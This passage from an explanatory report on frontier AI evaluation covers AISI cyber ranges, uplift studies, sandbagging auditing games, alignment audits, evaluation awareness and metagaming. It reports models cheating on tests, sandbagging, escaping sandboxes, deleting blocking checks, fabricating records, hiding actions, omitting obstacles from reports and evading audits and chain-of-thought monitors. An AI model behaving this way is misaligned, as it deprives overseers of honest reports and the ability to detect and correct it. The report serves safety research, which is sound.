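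The model works on these tasks as an agent with a token limit. AISI also switches off the filters that developers put on their public products, to measure the model's underlying ability. To compare models with people, it timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and estimated the times for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports, for example, that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

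A model that succeeds even once without cheating has the ability under the test's conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different tools or more attempts. Developers therefore tend to ask whether they can rule out that a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

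Testers have to check for cheating because it is common. All the models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to get round the rules of the hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models did not reliably admit cheating when asked, so AISI's staff read the records of test runs before publishing a score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search its own records for cheating.

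The tasks are also only stand-ins for the acts developers fear. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that none of its tests of covert ability directly captures such acts, which include the model secretly copying itself out of the company's systems. This limits how well Anthropic can predict whether the model would succeed at them.

### The British results of 2026

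In July 2025 Anthropic and an outside partner, Pattern Labs, reported that Claude Opus 4 was much better at multi-step cyberattacks than earlier models. But Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) noted that the model still had trouble sticking to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. This difficulty was much less of a barrier nine months later.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level cyber puzzles. No model could complete any of these puzzles before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reported that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,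 so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial ones. A later version of the same model solved Cooling Tower too, so a test result can go out of date before the developer announces a new model.

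AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

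| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
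| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

AISI gave many caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to detect and respond to an attack. It was small, had no real users or cloud services, and lacked recent software updates and one important Windows defence. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. The test therefore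 does not show that the models could have got in from outside.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

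The setup error matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and never succeeded. The jump between generations therefore looks real. The fact that the safeguards were disabled is also less reassuring than it seems, because anyone can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. AISI found that the best of these models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, and Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects open models to match Astra during 2027.

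The security company Irregular had been more reserved about GPT-6 Astra. In September it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two testers' findings can both be right, since their targets differed and they may not mean the same thing by "hardened".

### How much a model helps a novice in biology

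Testers assess the risk of biological attacks in parts, because having a model carry one out would be unsafe and much of the work of an attack takes place in a laboratory. Some tests compare a model's knowledge with that of specialists. Others measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with other sources of information, usually the internet.

In March 2025, Anthropic described a small study in which its staff and recruits from an outside firm, Sepal AI, wrote plans for a hypothetical bioweapons scenario. Some used only the internet, while others also used Claude, in some cases a version less likely to refuse harmful requests. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but the highest-scoring plan from anyone with access to a model still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Biodefence experts who questioned the model disagreed about how much it had improved.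 Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

The study shows why an uplift test needs both a comparison group and an absolute standard. Anthropic needed the group that had only the internet to know whether Claude helped, and it needed experts to check the plans because a better plan may still be unworkable. Because the participants only wrote plans, the study did not measure whether a model can make up for a lack of practical skill. Later British evidence on that question was less comforting. In December 2025 the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) summarised two years of AISI's testing. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them, and were outperforming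 PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge.

Both findings predate the models of 2026. Uplift studies are hard to keep current because testers must recruit people and give them time to work, whereas software can score a hacking test. Testers also have to consider indirect routes to harm. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If agents can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

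### When every model passes

A test becomes saturated when every new model passes it. Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, went from hard to saturated in about two years. Anthropic's best model solved about 5% of them in early 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third a year later, with five attempts at each challenge. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives later scores for a single attempt: 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the challenges, for technical reasons. It no longer considers the benchmark informative enough.

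Despite their tie, Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure its ability. Academic researchers soon produced harder ones. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 since-repaired flaws in a widely used browser component, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control in 21 cases and Opus 4.6 in none.

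By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company already had a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%. Recent flaws are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, so the model is less likely to remember the answer.

Some of AISI's tests have also become too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview solves the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite every time. In one series of tests, AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens, partly because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but it means AISI deliberately understates what the newest models can do. AISI depends on its ranges for the harder questions, but one of them, Zero Energy, was already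 saturated when AISI first published results from it. AISI plans to improve that range's internal barriers and to test models starting both inside and outside the network.

Another response is to assume a model has a capability before a test confirms it. In late 2025 OpenAI's score on one set of hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% within a few months. The company then said it would plan for each new model as though it had reached "High" cyber capability, the level below Critical, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. This protects against a test that is too easy or comes too late, but the company still needs a test to distinguish High from Critical.

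### Scores that are too low

Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 10% for 5 attempts, 18% for 10 and 87% for 100. A tester who tries five times will therefore usually conclude that the model cannot do the task, even though an attacker who tries a hundred times will probably succeed.

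A series of failures is therefore weak evidence. If all ten attempts at a task fail, a tester using the usual 95% confidence level can conclude only that the true success rate is below about 26%. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of an attempt at about $10, even with a budget of 50 million tokens. A hundred attempts at the 2% task would therefore cost about $1,000, or $500 per success. An attacker might not get that many attempts against a real organisation, because a failed one can alert the defenders.

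Raising the token budget for each attempt can also improve results. About 8% of AISI's puzzles were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. In its tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last.

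AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones. A tester who keeps the budget fixed will therefore miss more of each new model's ability. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. A larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

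Better tools can also reveal an ability. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its models could not complete an attack on a simulated network of about 50 machines on their own, but that Claude reproduced an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data when given a set of tools built by security researchers. Problems in the test runs can also lower scores. When AISI reviewed 6,390 records of test runs, the problems it found included refusals and faulty tool use.

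Developers try to avoid such errors by improving the prompts and by testing versions of a model that refuse less. AISI now tests at several budgets and reports how the score changes between them. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. AISI regards even the perfect scores on Zero Energy as a minimum, because the models' unfamiliar behaviour suggested that they could do more than the test required.

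### Models that underperform on purpose

More attempts and larger budgets do not help if a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately holds back. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that models can recognise tests, imitate weaker systems and scheme in scenarios that researchers set up for the purpose. This is evidence that sandbagging is possible, not that a released model has hidden a dangerous ability from its developer. Sandbagging is a concern only when scores are low, so it does not apply to the Astra models' hacking on Zero Energy.

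Researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic played a game between two teams to find out whether testers would notice deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The team gave the other three models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the team investigating them.

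The other team spent 160 working hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It judged only one of the five correctly: it missed one sandbagger and mistook all three honest models for sandbaggers. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because they had learned to copy the answers of a genuinely weaker model.

The investigators then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still got three of the five wrong. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagger, but examples from other tests did not work. Training on the test example sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

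Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples from a test before trusting a low score. If a tester only needs to know how capable the model is, it does not matter why training raised the score. But the researchers caution that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own may resist such training better than one that someone has locked with a password. Their final game also involved only one team of investigators, and both sandbagging models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3.

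Anthropic tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without giving itself away. On one test, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the runs with long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models. This low rate is reassuring only if the model was trying to succeed. Anthropic looked for better prompts and also tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, but neither raised the success rate significantly. Reluctance to do harm therefore probably doesn't explain the low score.

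Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on the task itself, so it could not rule out that the model was sandbagging for other motives, especially as the model could probably tell it was being tested. Training the model directly to get past a monitor that reads its chain of thought would have taught it the skill Anthropic wanted to measure and produced an unrealistically high score. Anthropic suggests instead training a model to have a hidden goal, then testing whether it can keep that goal secret during realistic work.

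### Dangers that nobody listed

A test measures only what its designers chose to measure, even if it is hard and well funded and the model performs as well as it can. AISI's hacking results, for example, don't show whether the same models can manipulate people. Testers keep adding tests for other dangers, but someone has to think of each danger first. AISI has also published tests of fraud, persuasion, self-replication and escape from a sealed test environment.

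An open-ended task reduces this problem within the subject being tested. Zero Energy had no planted route, so AISI did not have to imagine how a model would solve it, and it saw kinds of problem-solving that had not appeared in its earlier ranges. AISI still saw them only because it had decided to test hacking.

Unlisted tendencies are even easier to miss, because a capability test scores only whether the model reached the goal. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview when its staff used the model for complex work, not in its evaluation suite. AISI discovered one such tendency by accident, when it misconfigured a hacking test and made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The test would have recorded an ordinary failure, but the attempt set off a security alert.

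## Open-ended audits for behaviour nobody listed

AISI learned of one model's tendency to attack outside systems only because a faulty test set off a security alert. Alignment auditors look for such tendencies on purpose by putting a model into many different situations. The behaviours they look for range from lying about finished work to using someone else's password.

### How an audit works

At Anthropic, models now do much of the investigating. A researcher or another model writes a short instruction suggesting a situation to explore, such as the model under test coming across evidence of fraud while sorting a company's files. The investigator model turns this into a scenario by writing the background, playing the user over many turns, and making up the results when the model under test tries to use a tool. If nothing interesting happens, the investigator can change the story or try a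 different reply.

A separate model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception and flattery. Researchers read the transcripts with the most extreme scores and group similar cases to see whether they have found a one-off or a pattern.

The April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview used about 2,300 sessions and 30 measures, according to *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card. People can closely read only a fraction of those sessions. The judge's measures are themselves a kind of list, so a strange behaviour that fits none of them may go unnoticed unless someone happens to read the right transcript. Because Anthropic often uses Claude models to judge other Claude models, a judge could in principle cover up for the model it is scoring. Anthropic considered this and thought it unlikely.

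In October 2025 Anthropic publicly released Petri, one of its auditing tools. In a trial on 14 models from several companies, researchers supplied 111 starting instructions, and Petri ran and scored the conversations. When models found apparent wrongdoing at an invented company, some tried to report it to outsiders, even if the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspected that the models were responding more to a familiar story pattern than to any harm.

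Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures a behaviour that someone has already noticed. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios to test how often and how strongly a model shows it. Anthropic tried it on ten models with deliberately trained quirks, and it distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model. Anthropic also used Bloom to study whether models favour themselves when they act as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less when it had more time to reason, mostly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge.

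OpenAI uses similar auditors. Its *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes agents with a large computing budget that change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to get out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to recover lost data. Some models made up replacement records without telling the user. Once researchers confirm a finding, they build a fixed test for it so they can compare later models.

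### What developers have found

Anthropic's researchers let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without giving them a task, and the company published the results in the model's system card in May 2025. In nearly every conversation, the copies turned to the nature of consciousness. Over about 30 turns, they typically moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual themes, and sometimes to Sanskrit, strings of emoji or near silence.

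Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of audit sessions in which the model had a task or role, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody has shown that the behaviour is dangerous. A list of risks written in advance would probably not have included it, and a test that ended after one answer would have missed it.

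Project Vend also depended on giving a model time. Anthropic set it up in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

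At the end of March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist either, and its replies became irritable when someone pointed this out. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It eventually explained the episode as an April Fools' joke. Anthropic could not say what had caused the confusion.

A second phase, which Anthropic described that December, used newer models and added another Claude agent as the manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk the agents into bad deals. On some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence", much as the copies of Opus 4 had done.

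Andon Labs also runs a simulated version in which models compete and are explicitly told to maximise profit. An early version of Mythos Preview was far more aggressive in it than Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and did things neither of them did. This was one of the audit's few discouraging results. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released on nearly every measure, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, whose clients can end up in more danger than a novice's because the expert takes them on harder climbs.

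The main problem was recklessness. When Mythos Preview struggled with a user's task, it sometimes took excessive measures to finish it, and in rare cases it seemed to hide what it had done. All the severe cases involved early versions, before Anthropic made some of its most effective changes to training. In one transcript the model had several submissions to choose from, all unfairly good, and picked a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

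An outside partner also gave an early version of the model a research project in which an AI had already begun small acts of sabotage. The early version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Anthropic noted that this starting point was artificial, and rated the overall risk from the model's misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the mountain guide comparison because clients can choose not to climb, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane. The objection is fair, but it concerns who bears the risk and doesn't dispute Anthropic's estimate of how large the risk is.

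Events that summer did more to change Anthropic's estimate of the risk. In June, the company judged Claude Mythos 5 slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview and reported that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake. Anthropic later investigated incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributed them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both, so the company's audits had found the right kind of behaviour but underestimated how serious it could become. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

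### The newest models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models, released on 9 November, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

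OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Sol tried to get round a warning or access restriction in 64% of test runs, and Astra in 19%. In another test, researchers gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of attempts. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol when OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks.

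Most of these are fixed tests for behaviour the developers had already seen. They show that training can reduce a fault once someone has found it. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported similar results on most alignment tests for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

### Planting a goal for auditors to find

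A developer cannot tell from the problems its auditors find how much they have missed. To find out, researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask people who haven't been told what the misbehaviour is to discover it.

Anthropic described its first exercise of this kind in March 2025. Researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in RL. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and conceal its goal. The model also exploited biases that the second round of training had not covered.

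Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data succeeded within three days, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, failed. In July 2025 Anthropic reported giving the same task to an AI investigator, which found the model's goal in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

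By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had held four exercises to test its audits. The auditors detected the misaligned model in the first three but missed the one in the fourth. That model put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with a shared memory file, and the auditors never reproduced those conditions. Anthropic's monitors caught the bad code, and its checks on training data flagged the material the researchers had used. The model would have done no harm given how Anthropic was using its models at the time, though a new tool could have changed that.

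Three out of four is a good record, but it is weak evidence of how often auditors would catch a real problem. The researchers chose each secret, and in the latest exercise they did not train the model to hide its behaviour outside the conditions that triggered it. A real problem might be harder to catch if the model had a reason to hide it, or easier if it arose by accident.

Auditors who can see only a model's answers are at a particular disadvantage. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) used extra training or a prompt instruction to make models hide what they knew about a subject such as athletes or wars. They then trained a detector on short stories written by honest and concealing models. The stories were unrelated to the hidden subject, because a real auditor would not know what to ask about.

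The detector recognised hiding that came from extra training more than 95% of the time, partly because the training made the models' writing more repetitive. It only sometimes recognised prompted hiding in models of about 8 billion parameters, and with models of 70 billion or more it did no better than guessing, even in the easiest version of the task. Ten computer science students, looking at small models, identified prompted hiding 64% of the time. Ashok and colleagues argue that developers should let auditors examine the model itself.

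### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness threatens audits even when nobody has planted a secret in the model. To measure it, researchers count how often a model writes, in its answer or chain of thought, that it may be in a test. They also look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity, since it may not appear in the text.

The problem became prominent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. During one audit, the model told the investigator that it thought it was being tested and would prefer honesty about what was happening. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Anthropic suggested earlier models may also have recognised invented scenarios and played along. If so, some older results are less reliable than they looked.

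The rates in the table come from Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, *Overview*, OpenAI's system card and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Where researchers looked | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Audit sessions | Model objected to the test or refused to answer | 13% |
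| Claude Mythos Preview | Audit sessions | Model privately considered that it might be in a test | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Audit sessions | Internal signs of awareness that influenced a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Audit sessions | Same as for Opus 5 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Audit sessions | Same as for Opus 5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit sessions | Same as for Opus 5 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | Awareness in the chain of thought | 2.8% |
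| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | Awareness in the chain of thought | 9.6% |

Only rows that use the same measure are comparable. OpenAI's rates are probably lower partly because the tasks came from real work. But within each company's figures, newer models generally notice tests more often. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

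For the last four Claude models in the table, a judge used evidence from the model's internal activity to score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness affected something the model chose to do. cheema points out that Anthropic reported the share of sessions scoring 6 or more for Mythos 5.2 but said little about how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. Without that information, a reader who knows that awareness mattered in 43% of sessions cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

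### Does it change what models do?

A model may behave well in an audit because it suspects a test. The results for Sonnet 4.5 partly support this concern. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity they had linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test prompted the model to apply its principles, and saw no sign of intent to deceive.

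The same experiment made Mythos Preview somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the operator, but had little effect on its tendency towards deception and power-seeking.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment done after the model's release, found a much larger effect. It used a task that tempted models to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and compared the models on a single task, as peralice acknowledges. But if the result holds more widely, part of Fable 5.2's good record may depend on its detecting that its behaviour is being tested.

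Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what it had expected. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. A model that treats the test as rewarding task completion, for example, may ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

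A model may also wrongly think it is in a test. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people's software during one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

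Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as serious evidence even if the model says it believes the situation is fake. If testers accepted that excuse, a developer could dismiss almost any alarming audit result. The model might also make the same excuse when it is acting on the real internet.

### Reasoning about the grader

Reinforcement learning may partly explain the growing awareness. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, rather than about the task itself. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guess about what earns a high score may be wrong.

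The researchers studied an early version of OpenAI's o3 model during RL meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had never trained on alignment scenarios. Metagaming in the wider sense also increased in tests of ability. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work, so the researchers had to read many transcripts before they could recognise these references.

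Metagaming didn't reliably make the model behave better. In many scenarios it misbehaved as often as before, or more often. Safety training then had very different effects from one scenario to the next:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after safety training | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on questions to avoid an unwanted consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

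The researchers could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row meant that the model had better motives or only that it had stopped writing its calculations down. For the same reason, they are wary of training directly against metagaming, because a model might learn to hide it and auditors would lose one of the few signs they have. While models still write down their reasoning, the researchers are using it to check other detection methods.

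OpenAI now tracks the problem in its system cards. For Astra, it looked separately for cases where the model behaved well, apparently because it had reasoned about oversight. Another model judged this by reading Astra's chain of thought, and OpenAI cautions that this method cannot prove what caused the behaviour.

### Attempts to make tests more convincing

The simplest remedy is to make the tests more realistic. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its investigator model give the target model real tools on isolated computers. Some sessions also included copies of Anthropic's own code and started from its users' actual work. Anthropic did not measure how much more convincing these changes made the tests. OpenAI warns that any such gain may be temporary, because newer models may recognise a scenario as artificial even if earlier ones did not.

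Developers can also replay real conversations with a new model, or suppress its internal signs of suspecting a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic had no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests, and it did not combine suppression with its most realistic sessions.

Anthropic relied most on observing how the model behaved when its own staff used it for real work, where there was no test for the model to recognise. But everyday work seldom includes the extreme situations that auditors invent, so a model might pass both the audits and this monitoring and still misbehave in a rare situation outside the company.

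### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose auditors run 2,300 sessions and never see a certain behaviour. If the sessions were a random sample of real use, they could be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than about 1 session in 770. An audit of this size would still have a nearly 80% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions, and that fault would appear about 100 times in a million sessions of real use. Auditors improve their chances of finding faults by choosing situations likely to cause trouble, but the sessions are then no longer a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate a precise limit on how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

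How much reassurance an audit gives also depends on the kind of misalignment. Anthropic distinguishes a model that pursues bad aims in most situations from one that is safe except in a few unusual ones. It considers the first kind more dangerous but easier for an audit to find, because many situations would expose it. For the second kind, it relies more on internal use and monitoring.

Redwood Research disputes the reassuring part of this argument. If a model often detects that it is being audited and can then hide its aims, auditors should not expect to catch it, even if it is misaligned in every context. Redwood therefore wants developers to measure how well their models could evade an audit, and to trust a clean result only as far as those measurements justify.

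Anthropic has tested whether models can take a harmless action at a specified low rate, because a model that misbehaved rarely enough could go undetected in an audit. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a long identification code. None of the models could do it under more realistic conditions, and Mythos Preview was worse at it than the two older models. These results, together with Mythos Preview's results on secret side tasks, gave Anthropic moderate confidence that the model could not have hidden consistently bad aims from its auditors.

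Developers have to re-establish that confidence for each model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz notes that Mythos 5.2 is better at covert action than its predecessors, though Anthropic did not think it good enough to undermine the company's argument. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but worries about presenting each model as a small change from the last, because developers can keep relying on an argument after its premises no longer hold. OpenAI's evidence on Astra raises the same difficulty. The model behaved better than Sol in most tests, but it was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when researchers told it to underperform in secret, it could do so without detection.

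A clean audit is good evidence that a model has no common, obvious fault in the kinds of situation the auditors tried. It is much weaker evidence about rare faults, or about a model that can recognise the audit and hide its faults. Models are getting better at recognising audits and at hiding faults from them, which fits Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026 that auditing was getting hard.

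## Reading the model's internal activity

A model that detects an audit can change its answers without mentioning the audit in its chain of thought. But its developer can still record the calculations that produce those answers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the recorded numbers represent. They sometimes find signs of a behaviour before it appears in any answer, or explain one that someone has already noticed.

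A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with the input text. A single activation seldom means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many activations, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

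### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of parts that people have some chance of recognising:

activations ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + ...

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, and the f in front of it is the strength of that direction in the text. The term b is a constant. The autoencoder learns the directions from a large sample of activations. It is trained to keep the sum close to the original list while leaving nearly every f at zero, which is why it is called sparse.

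Researchers call each direction a feature. To find out what a feature represents, they read the passages in which it is strongest, often with another model's help. If those passages are all sarcastic, they might label the feature "sarcasm". They can then test the label by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes. If the label is right, the model's writing should become more sarcastic.

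### Probes for one known property

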